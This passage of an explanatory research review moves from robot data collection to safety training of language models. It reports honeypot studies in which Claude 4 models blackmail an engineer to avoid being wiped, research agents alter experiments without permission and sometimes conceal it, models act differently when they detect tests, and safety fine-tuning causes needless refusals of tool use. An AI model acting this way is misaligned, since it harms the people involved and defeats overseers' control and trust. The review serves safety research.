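where n is the number of lighting demonstrations, n₀ is the number of other demonstrations, and a and b are fitted constants, with b negative. Repeating this for every factor shows where extra demonstrations should raise overall success most. No new demonstrations are necessary to draw the curves, but training and testing the policies takes time. Zha and colleagues therefore usually treat factors in pairs, which reduces the work for five factors to 12 policies.

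They studied eight factors: table texture, lighting, camera position, distracting objects, background, table height, object position and the robot's starting position. The table gives average success rates in per cent over five simulated tasks, after adding 20 or 100 demonstrations.

| Where the new demonstrations go | 20 added | 100 added |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of factors with the steepest curve | 54.9 | 66.9 |
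| Factor with the lowest success rate | 50.8 | 58.5 |
| Equally to all factors | 48.1 | 55.4 |
| According to weights from worst-case training | 45.0 | 47.2 |

Choosing the factor with the steepest curve worked better than choosing the one the robot failed on most. A robot may fail on a factor for reasons that another 100 demonstrations won't address.

On real robots, the method had the highest success rate in every task, by up to 26 percentage points. Zha and colleagues tested each policy in only about 12 to 20 trials. With 20 trials, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 11 points, so the size of any single gain is uncertain. They also tried a version that needs no robot trials to draw the curves. It replaces the success rate with the similarity between the policy's internal features for training and test images, and it did almost as well.

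The advantage faded with larger starting datasets. In a simulated peg-insertion task, Zha and colleagues started with 480 demonstrations and added 500 more. The policy succeeded 56.5% of the time when all 500 went to the steepest pair and 63.0% when they were split equally among the factors. Success had been 67.1% after adding only 20 to the steepest pair. The fitted curve can't predict a fall like this, because it always rises with n. Zha and colleagues suggest that performance had levelled off and that the measurements were noisy. All the simulated policies also had the same number of training updates, so those with more data made fewer passes through it, which may have contributed to the fall.

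### A procedure for collecting data

These studies suggest the following procedure:

1. List the factors that could differ in use, including the camera, the robot itself and the surroundings.
2. Starting from a setting where the policy works, change one factor at a time by several amounts. For table height, this might mean raising the table by 2, 5 and 10 cm.
3. Collect demonstrations first where success falls most steeply within the changes expected in use. If there is time, train a few policies with some of each factor's data removed, to check that more data would help.
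4. Record values one factor at a time, preferably in a Stair pattern. Record full combinations only for factors that affect the same movement.
5. Keep one factor and one combination out of the collection, and test on them at the end.

With five factors at four values each, step 2 has 16 settings. Testing each setting 20 times would take 320 trials, and the results would still be accurate only to within about 10 percentage points. A developer can start with fewer trials and add more where the outcome is close.

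If the policy fails on the held-out combination, the developer can't count on it to combine those factors and should record demonstrations that combine them. If it fails on the held-out factor, the training data don't make it robust to every change the developer left off the list. Once the developer collects data to fix either failure, that test is no longer independent and needs a replacement.

Recent benchmarks already do a version of the second step. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changes seven factors separately in simulation, including the camera position, lighting and wording of the instructions. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) used six of these factors to test six open vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The models performed well when the lighting changed, but their average success rate was 58% when the camera moved and 60% when the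 robot changed. Xiaomi-Robotics-0, which had the best average on the unmodified tasks, succeeded only 40% of the time with a moved camera.

The contrast can be even larger within a single model. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), changing the lighting lowered one model's success rate by 1.6 points, while changing the camera position lowered it from 88.6% to 9.8%. Lighting and camera changes have no common unit, so part of the difference may come from how large the benchmark made each change. Testing each at several magnitudes would show how far the camera can move before the policy fails.

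### Factors missing from the list

Varying some factors in the training data can make a policy less robust to others. Gao and colleagues left distracting objects out of their five factors because early policies had handled them easily. When training didn't include the existing robot dataset, a policy trained only on the base setting succeeded in all 15 trials with new distracting objects, while the policy trained on L data and the one trained on Stair data each succeeded in only 9. The varied data may have introduced accidental correlations between factors. With the existing dataset added, all three policies succeeded in every trial.

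Merging datasets can also create accidental correlations. Suppose one laboratory records only drawer tasks, with a camera on the left, and another records only cup tasks, with a camera on the right. The merged data includes both camera positions, but each appears with only one task, so a policy could use the camera position to decide what to do. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) traces such shortcuts to low diversity within each part of a merged dataset and large differences between the parts.

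In simulation, developers can vary only what the simulator represents. Cha and colleagues show that changing a simulator's parameters has the same effect as adding certain forces at the robot's joints. A simple simulator can't produce some of the forces found in real gears and motors, however widely its parameters vary. Cha and colleagues therefore add forces from a small neural network whose weights change at random in every episode. These forces depend on the robot's position and motion, so they can imitate simulator errors that developers haven't identified. Policies trained this way were more robust than those trained with ordinary randomisation, both in simulation and on a full-sized humanoid. Developers must still choose a maximum size for the forces.

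## Safety training of language models: chat data and agent tasks

Robot developers can leave one factor out of training and see whether the policy copes with it. Language model developers unintentionally ran a similar test when they turned chat models into agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools such as email, web browsers and code editors, but often still used conversations for safety training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe the failures that followed in Anthropic's Claude 4 models and their attempts to fix them.

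In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from a huge collection, much of it from the web. Developers then train the model to act as an assistant, partly on example conversations (supervised fine-tuning) and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. For Claude 4, the vast majority of the data meant to make the model helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary chat with no tool use.

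### Missing coverage or bad incentives

In one of Anthropic's tests, the model manages email for a fictional organisation. It reads that someone named Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes threatened to reveal the affair unless Kyle cancelled the wipe. Tests that offer the model an unethical way to reach its goal are called honeypots. Kutasov and colleagues used three, covering blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average.

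According to *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026), chat and agent work differ in at least four ways. An agent's input is a long stream of messages, files and tool results, in which nobody points out the moral issue. The agent produces a series of actions instead of one reply, and it reacts to feedback from its surroundings over many steps. The software around the model, called a scaffold, adds memory and planning. Chat-only training data hardly vary in any of these ways. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite experiments in which models usually refused harmful requests in chat but often carried them out as agents, though they call the evidence preliminary.

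Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail. The safety training might have rewarded it by accident, or training for other abilities might have encouraged it. The safety training might also have left a gap, so that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about scheming AIs.

The researchers think this gap was largely responsible for the misbehaviour. Improving the safety data reduced it, as did adding 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of stories about well-behaved AIs before an otherwise unchanged fine-tuning stage. The models' behaviour kept improving during reinforcement learning, even in a model without these additions, so the rewards did not seem to be the cause.

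This last piece of evidence is weaker than it looks because the experiment's reinforcement learning used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, so it could not show whether rewards for coding or other abilities encourage blackmail. The success of the stories doesn't settle this question either, since good examples could also counteract a bad incentive.

Another result fits a gap in safety training better than it fits a general incentive to reach goals by any means. In a version of the sabotage honeypot, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This would be expected if safety training had attached to a character called Claude, but there is no obvious reason the effect of a general incentive would depend on the name. The model still misbehaved quite often when the AI was named Claude, so the name explains only part of the problem.

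### The quality of the answers

Kutasov and colleagues generated tens of thousands of new honeypots very similar to those in the test, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model had behaved correctly. Training on these transcripts lowered misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%.

They then kept the same kind of scenario and changed the answers. While generating the new answers, they used the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) to instruct the model to weigh honesty, social norms and the limits of its own judgement. They deleted these instructions before training. The earlier answers had often just ignored the temptation, whereas the new ones more often explained why giving in would be wrong. Training on the best version cut misbehaviour to about 3%. The results were similar when every dataset contained exactly 8,000 transcripts, so the number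 of examples doesn't explain the difference.

In a third dataset, less similar to the test, a user faces the dilemma and asks for advice. For example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to let automated defences disrupt more of the network without human approval. A copy of Claude drafted each answer, and another copy rewrote it to fit the relevant part of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how the model should behave.

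| Added training data | Misbehaviour on the honeypots (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| Similar honeypots, plain safe answers, about 30M tokens | 15 |
| Similar honeypots, answers with ethical reasoning, about 30M tokens | about 3 |
| The same, about 85M tokens | about 1 |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting | 19 |
| Advice to users, with the final rewriting, 3M tokens | about 1 |

The quality of the answers made a large difference with both kinds of scenario, while the scenarios' similarity to the test made little difference. With weaker answers, the honeypots, which resembled the test, gave 15% and the advice gave 19%. With the best answers, both gave about 1%, and the advice needed only a twenty-eighth as much data. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the datasets differ in size and the unrewritten advice had already come from a model with helpful instructions.

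Training a model on the reasons for a behavior may matter because a refusal alone is compatible with many rules. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small language model on documents that explained the same cheese preferences differently. One copy's documents attributed them to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American things. Both copies then learned from identical chats in which the assistant preferred, for instance, cream cheese to Brie. These choices fit either value, and the explanations determined which one each copy learned. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

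Training coverage affected results on broader tests. The model trained on advice scored best overall on an older version of Anthropic's automated safety assessment, which covers many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on honeypots did not reduce misbehaviour on such held-out measures. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on synthetic honeypots, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on honeypots. Adding training data that resemble a test can therefore make the test less informative without making the model much safer.

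The advice data were closer to the honeypots than their form suggests. Kutasov and colleagues generated them from a description of the behaviour that worried them, a willingness to take extreme action to advance the model's own interests. The users could typically reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. The data thus covered the relevant kind of decision but didn't show the model acting on its own with tools.

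In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues varied the form of the data directly. They took reinforcement-learning tasks in which a user makes a harmful request and added tool descriptions and more varied, complex system prompts, leaving the request unchanged. The tools were never useful for the request. Models trained on a mixture that included these versions improved faster on the honeypots. The researchers describe the gain as small but significant in their results section, but write in the introduction that the change "substantially reduced" misbehaviour. Because the tools and system prompts changed together, the experiment can't show which of them helped.

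### Single-turn training that carried over to agents

Two other projects improved agents by training on single exchanges between a user and an assistant. Both started from a model spec, a document that sets out how a model should behave and often why.

Li and colleagues add a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, where the model reads documents about the spec. For their main experiment, they wrote a spec about self-preservation. It explains, for example, why fear of termination can distort judgement and why a model should distrust arguments that the end justifies the means. After the model had read 41 million tokens of documents about this spec, they fine-tuned it on ordinary conversations that followed the spec.

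*SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026), from Apple and Johns Hopkins University, had a model write its own training tasks. Starting from 935 brief scenarios, the model wrote pairs of dilemmas in which changing one fact, such as whether someone has authorised an action, changes the right response. It also wrote marking criteria for each dilemma, answered it with the spec in view, and graded the answers. The researchers then trained the model on the best answers, with the spec removed.

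Both projects compare their method with deliberative alignment, which trains a model on answers that include reasoning about the spec. The table gives average misbehaviour rates, in per cent, on the blackmail scenario and related agent tests.

| Model and project | Before | Deliberative alignment | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Li and colleagues | 68 | 48 | 5 |
| Qwen3-32B, Li and colleagues | 54 | 14 | 7 |
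| Qwen 3.6-27B, Zhang and colleagues | 79.1 | 11.6 | 3.8 |

Even the comparison method carried over well to agents in two of the three cases. On Qwen3-32B, Li and colleagues found that it also came close to zero with up to 80,000 conversations. The documents mainly reduced the fine-tuning data needed, by a factor of about 10 in that comparison and 40 to 60 when the conversations contained no written reasoning.

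The paired tasks in SIGMA resemble a remedy for the colour shortcut. The model can't use a cue that both tasks in a pair share, such as the setting or an ominous tone, to work out which response is right, so it has to rely on the fact that differs. But the main ablations don't isolate the pairing, so its contribution is unknown. Removing the step where the model checks and revises its tasks raised misbehaviour from 9.0% to 20.3% in a version trained by reinforcement learning.

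Writing more tasks from the same scenarios soon stopped helping. Misbehaviour fell to 9.8% with one attempt per scenario and to 1.1% with two, but was 3.8% with eight. Robot policies likewise stopped benefiting from more demonstrations of the same environment and object. Zhang and colleagues did not vary the number of starting scenarios, so their results don't show how many different scenarios a model needs.

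The gains were also uneven. On AgentHarm, which measures how far an agent carries out harmful requests, SIGMA lowered the score only from 22.6 to 14.8. When the researchers switched off the model's reasoning before it answered, its misbehaviour on the blackmail tests rose to 38.4%, still less than half the original model's 84.0% under the same condition. Much of the transfer to agents seems to depend on the model reasoning through the dilemma before it answers.

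### Results that count against breadth alone

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a case in which the effect of training faded with distance. The researchers used three copies of a model about the size of OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. They trained one on 230,000 documents about AIs making good choices, another on 230,000 documents about AIs making bad choices, and the third on neither set. They then gave all three the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

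On multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios, the copies ranked as expected, with the one trained on good examples first and the one trained on bad examples last. In a wider range of chat tests, the two copies trained on documents mostly did about equally well, and at least as well as the third. On agent tests, including tests for secretly breaking rules and cheating on impossible coding problems, the three averages did not differ significantly. On one chat benchmark, the copy trained on bad examples did better than the one trained on good examples. OpenAI suggests that training on either kind of example may simply make the topic of misbehaviour more salient.

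In *Teaching Claude Why*, just over 300 million tokens of documents about the constitution, including some stories, cut blackmail from more than 60% to 25%. OpenAI had less success with about 340 million tokens, so the amount of text doesn't explain the difference. Anthropic's documents discussed a whole set of principles in many formats, while OpenAI's described fictional choices. Anthropic also fine-tuned its models on general assistant chats afterwards. OpenAI's good examples did reduce blackmail, though, in a simplified, chat-based version of the same scenario.

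Safe behaviour may also be harder to transfer between tasks than ability, as Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* Their argument uses the Lipschitz constant L of a function, the largest change in its output per unit of change in its input. If a new task is at distance δ from the nearest training task, the right behaviour can differ from what the model learned there by up to Lδ. A larger L therefore requires training tasks that are closer together to keep this difference within the same bound. If tasks vary along five independent axes, doubling L multiplies the number of training tasks needed by 2⁵ = 32.

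Their theorem concerns a controller for a simple system whose state x changes according to

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + Dwₜ,

where u is the controller's action and w a disturbance. A task is a matrix Q that sets the cost of each kind of deviation from zero, and a fixed matrix R sets the cost of acting. The ordinary controller minimises the expected cost. The safe one minimises the cost under the worst disturbances of a given total size. Under some technical conditions, the functions from task to controller satisfy

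L_safe ≥ α³ / (‖A‖(2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)) × L_ordinary,

where ‖·‖ is the size of a matrix and α is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how the matrices line up.

With a single state variable, α is 1. If B and R are also 1, the factor is 1/(6|A|). At A = 0.05, the safe controller is at least 3.3 times as sensitive to the task. The conditions allow A up to about 0.26, but above 1/6 the factor is less than 1, so the theorem no longer proves that safety is harder. In simulations, Slutzky and colleagues found the safe controller more sensitive even for A above 1/6.

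They also trained networks to imitate a safe teacher or an ordinary one. The table gives the imitation error, whose units differ between settings.

| Setting | Teacher | Training tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear control | Ordinary | 1.4 | 34 |
| Linear control | Safe | 2.2 | 4,018 |
| Simulated quadcopter | Ordinary | 0.3 | 25 |
| Simulated quadcopter | Avoids banned zones | 0.6 | 145 |
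| Simulated quadcopter | Withstands disturbances | 0.7 | 194 |
| Customer-records software | Ordinary | 15.8 | 16.9 |
| Customer-records software | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |

The last two rows are closest to real agents. A small Llama model learned to use the software by copying GPT-5.2, a much stronger model. The safe teacher, for instance, warned users about invalid email addresses and told them before saving personal information. The student copied both teachers about equally well on familiar tasks, but copied the safe one much less well on new tasks.

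This result may have another explanation. The teacher had the safety requirements in its input, while the student saw only the task, the web pages and past actions, so it had to work out the requirements from demonstrations. Training on demonstrations did least well in the experiments with Claude. Giving the student the requirements, or training it on the reasons for them, might have narrowed the gap. Slutzky and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only imitation.

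Safety sometimes carries over to new tools. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) set up several defences against attacks spread over many turns, using 55 tasks in a file system, and tested them in eight other environments, including GitLab and a shopping site. Attacks on unprotected agents succeeded 41.0% to 63.4% of the time, depending on the model. One defence, MAGE, reduced this to between 15.9% and 33.6%, and the paper's own method reduced it further in nearly every combination of model and environment. This may be because an attack that splits a harmful goal into harmless-looking steps has much the same structure whichever tools it uses.

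Results are also mixed for separate safety classifiers that monitor a model's conversations. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) found that training these classifiers on more kinds of failure helped with some kinds absent from the training data, but not with most.

Training on agent tasks covers variation that chat data lacks, but it can make an agent less useful. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a four-billion-parameter model after fine-tuning on AgentAlign, a safety dataset for agents. The model's score on multi-step tool use fell from 64% to 17% because it had learned to refuse or avoid tool calls. The AgentAlign paper had reported little loss, but on easier tasks. SIGMA, however, left performance on AgentHarm's harmless tasks unchanged.

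Models that pass old test scenarios still fail in some new ones. Claude Opus 4.5 misbehaved in none of Anthropic's original blackmail tests. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed models in a fictional AI laboratory as research agents that had objected to an experiment. Opus 4.5 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs, and the newer Opus 4.6 did so in 13, though both told the team what they had done. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened in 19 runs and concealed it in 11.

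Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for failures and adapted this scenario partly to Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the rates don't show how often models fail in ordinary use. *The Shadow Self* (2026) tested 21 agents on different scenarios and found risky actions in all of them. The lowest rate was 10.7%, for Claude 4.5.

### Herd's proposal to broaden the data

Seth Herd proposes broadening alignment data by adding decisions that a chatbot rarely faces, such as whether to evade human control, what to do with an opportunity to gain great power, and how to think about its own goals. Herd also proposes varying the incidental context of each decision, including the setting, details, length and amount of reasoning allowed. Most of the training would still cover expected uses, with a small share covering much more unusual cases.

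Anthropic's experiments support both parts of the proposal to some extent. The advice data added relevant decisions, and the unused tools added incidental context. The advice data had by far the larger measured effect, though the two experiments used different training methods. The content of the answers mattered more than either in the honeypot experiments, but the proposal gives it less weight.

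One commenter objected that someone who can generate good answers to unusual dilemmas might as well use the generator itself when the model is in use. Herd replied that training makes good judgement more habitual and require less effort, and that a developer can both train the model and use the generator. In the rewriting step of *Teaching Claude Why*, for example, a model with the constitution in its context produced better answers than it would have without it, and training passed some of that improvement on to a model that didn't have the constitution in its context.

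Herd also thinks it is dangerous to train a model to reason about its goals. If most of its training rewards ruthless pursuit of results and a final stage teaches it to conclude that it is a helpful assistant, a model that reasons well may notice the conflict and decide that the conclusion was wrong. Broader safety data would not remove the conflict. Kutasov and colleagues likewise warn that their methods don't replace sound rewards and would not stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating.

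### Choosing axes in language

There is no obvious unit for measuring how far apart two sentences are, as there is for table heights. Another commenter asked Herd how anyone could identify the relevant dimensions of text, or even say what lies inside a model's training distribution. The space of possible texts is so large that spreading the same amount of data over slightly more of it might leave every region almost empty.

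Herd answered that nobody knows how to describe these dimensions. Models seem to represent abstract properties such as harmlessness, and training can strengthen them. But it may strengthen a narrower property than the developer wanted, such as honesty only when someone can check.

An incomplete list of things to vary can still be useful, and the four differences between chat and agent work already suggest several. As with robots, developers can vary them one at a time, provided the model can combine what it learns about each. Letting a model invent the scenarios, as SIGMA does, avoids the need for a detailed list, but the model may leave out the same situations that were missing from its own training.

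Scaffolds, the software built around a model, are particularly hard to cover. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out that other companies can build their own once a model is available, so safety training inside one scaffold may not carry over to the rest. A developer can train with several scaffolds and test with another, but can't include scaffolds that don't exist yet.

### Scenarios that look like tests

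Real cases of an AI deciding whether to resist shutdown are rare, so developers have to invent nearly all their examples, and these may all look artificial. If every dangerous decision in training looks staged, the data are consistent with both a model that always behaves well and one that behaves well only when a scene looks staged. Both would behave well in further staged tests, so those tests can't distinguish them.

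This may have happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A commenter told Herd that Anthropic had already tried something like the proposal with that model, and that the model had become more aware of being tested. Herd agreed that this was bad news, but suggested that the examples might have been too few and too similar in form, in which case more varied contexts would help, though he was unsure how much.

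Evidence on how test recognition affects behaviour is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six open models it examined distinguish tests from real use somewhere in their internal activations. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which interventions that removed a model's awareness of being tested reliably increased misbehaviour. Some of that model's measured safety therefore depended on recognising the test.

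*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are in a test. In the laboratory scenario of Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in a test in 12 of 20 runs. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. Suspecting a test did not ensure good behaviour, but what a model writes is an imperfect sign of what it has recognised.

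One response is to make the scenarios more realistic. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite prompts so that users sounded less organised and didn't introduce themselves by name. Leaving out this step raised misbehaviour on the honeypots only from about 1% to 2%, within the margin of error. But the honeypots are themselves artificial, so they are a poor measure of the value of realism.

Developers can also base tests on real use. OpenAI's tests for deception continue anonymised ChatGPT conversations from the last turn. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, measures how well models can tell test transcripts from real ones. If they can't, good behaviour in the tests is better evidence of good behaviour in use. Using real transcripts helps most with everyday tasks, because developers have few transcripts of the rare decisions that worry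 Herd.

Models also mistake real use for tests. If important and unusual decisions generally look like tests, a model that behaves well when it suspects a test might also behave well when those decisions are real. Herd thinks such a model would be slightly better than one that can always tell the difference, but wouldn't rely on this effect.

### Stakes, autonomy and length

Some axes in language have an order, so magnitude has a practical meaning. Examples include the amount of money a decision involves ($100 or $10 million), the number of actions an agent takes between human approvals (one or a thousand), and the length of a task (four turns or four hundred). A developer can vary one of these, keep the rest of the scenario fixed, and see where behaviour changes.

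A longer task can carry a higher risk of a violation even if the model behaves the same way at every step. With an independent 1% chance of a violation per step, the chance of at least one is about 10% over 10 steps and 87% over 200. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) ran the same 180 scenarios, in which an automated attacker tries to mislead an agent, once with a limit of four turns and once with a limit of ten. In the category for instability over long tasks, the share of unsafe runs rose from 62.9% to 80.0%. A constant, independent risk per turn would have raised it to about 92%, so the risk was probably concentrated in certain scenarios or in the earlier turns.

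A long task can also change the information available to the model, because agents often summarise earlier steps to save space. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, a summary designed to keep task-relevant information may drop a safety rule that has not yet been needed. Short training examples don't cover this situation, even if they include the same rule.

Autonomy is harder to separate from the rest of a scenario. In *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), most of the ten models tested chose harmful actions in more than 65% of runs, and the rate reached 98.7% without external feedback. Half of the actions on offer were harmful by design, so these rates would probably be lower for agents free to choose their own actions. Removing feedback also makes an agent more autonomous in only one sense, since it doesn't give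 the agent more permissions or more time between human checks.

Realism becomes a problem again as the stakes rise. The prompt-writing instructions in *Teaching Claude Why* warn against situations that a model would not believe, such as being president of the United States. The advice dataset used problems with moderately high stakes. A developer can test whether a model that behaves well when handling a disputed invoice also behaves well when controlling a power grid, but scenarios with even higher stakes are increasingly hard to make believable.
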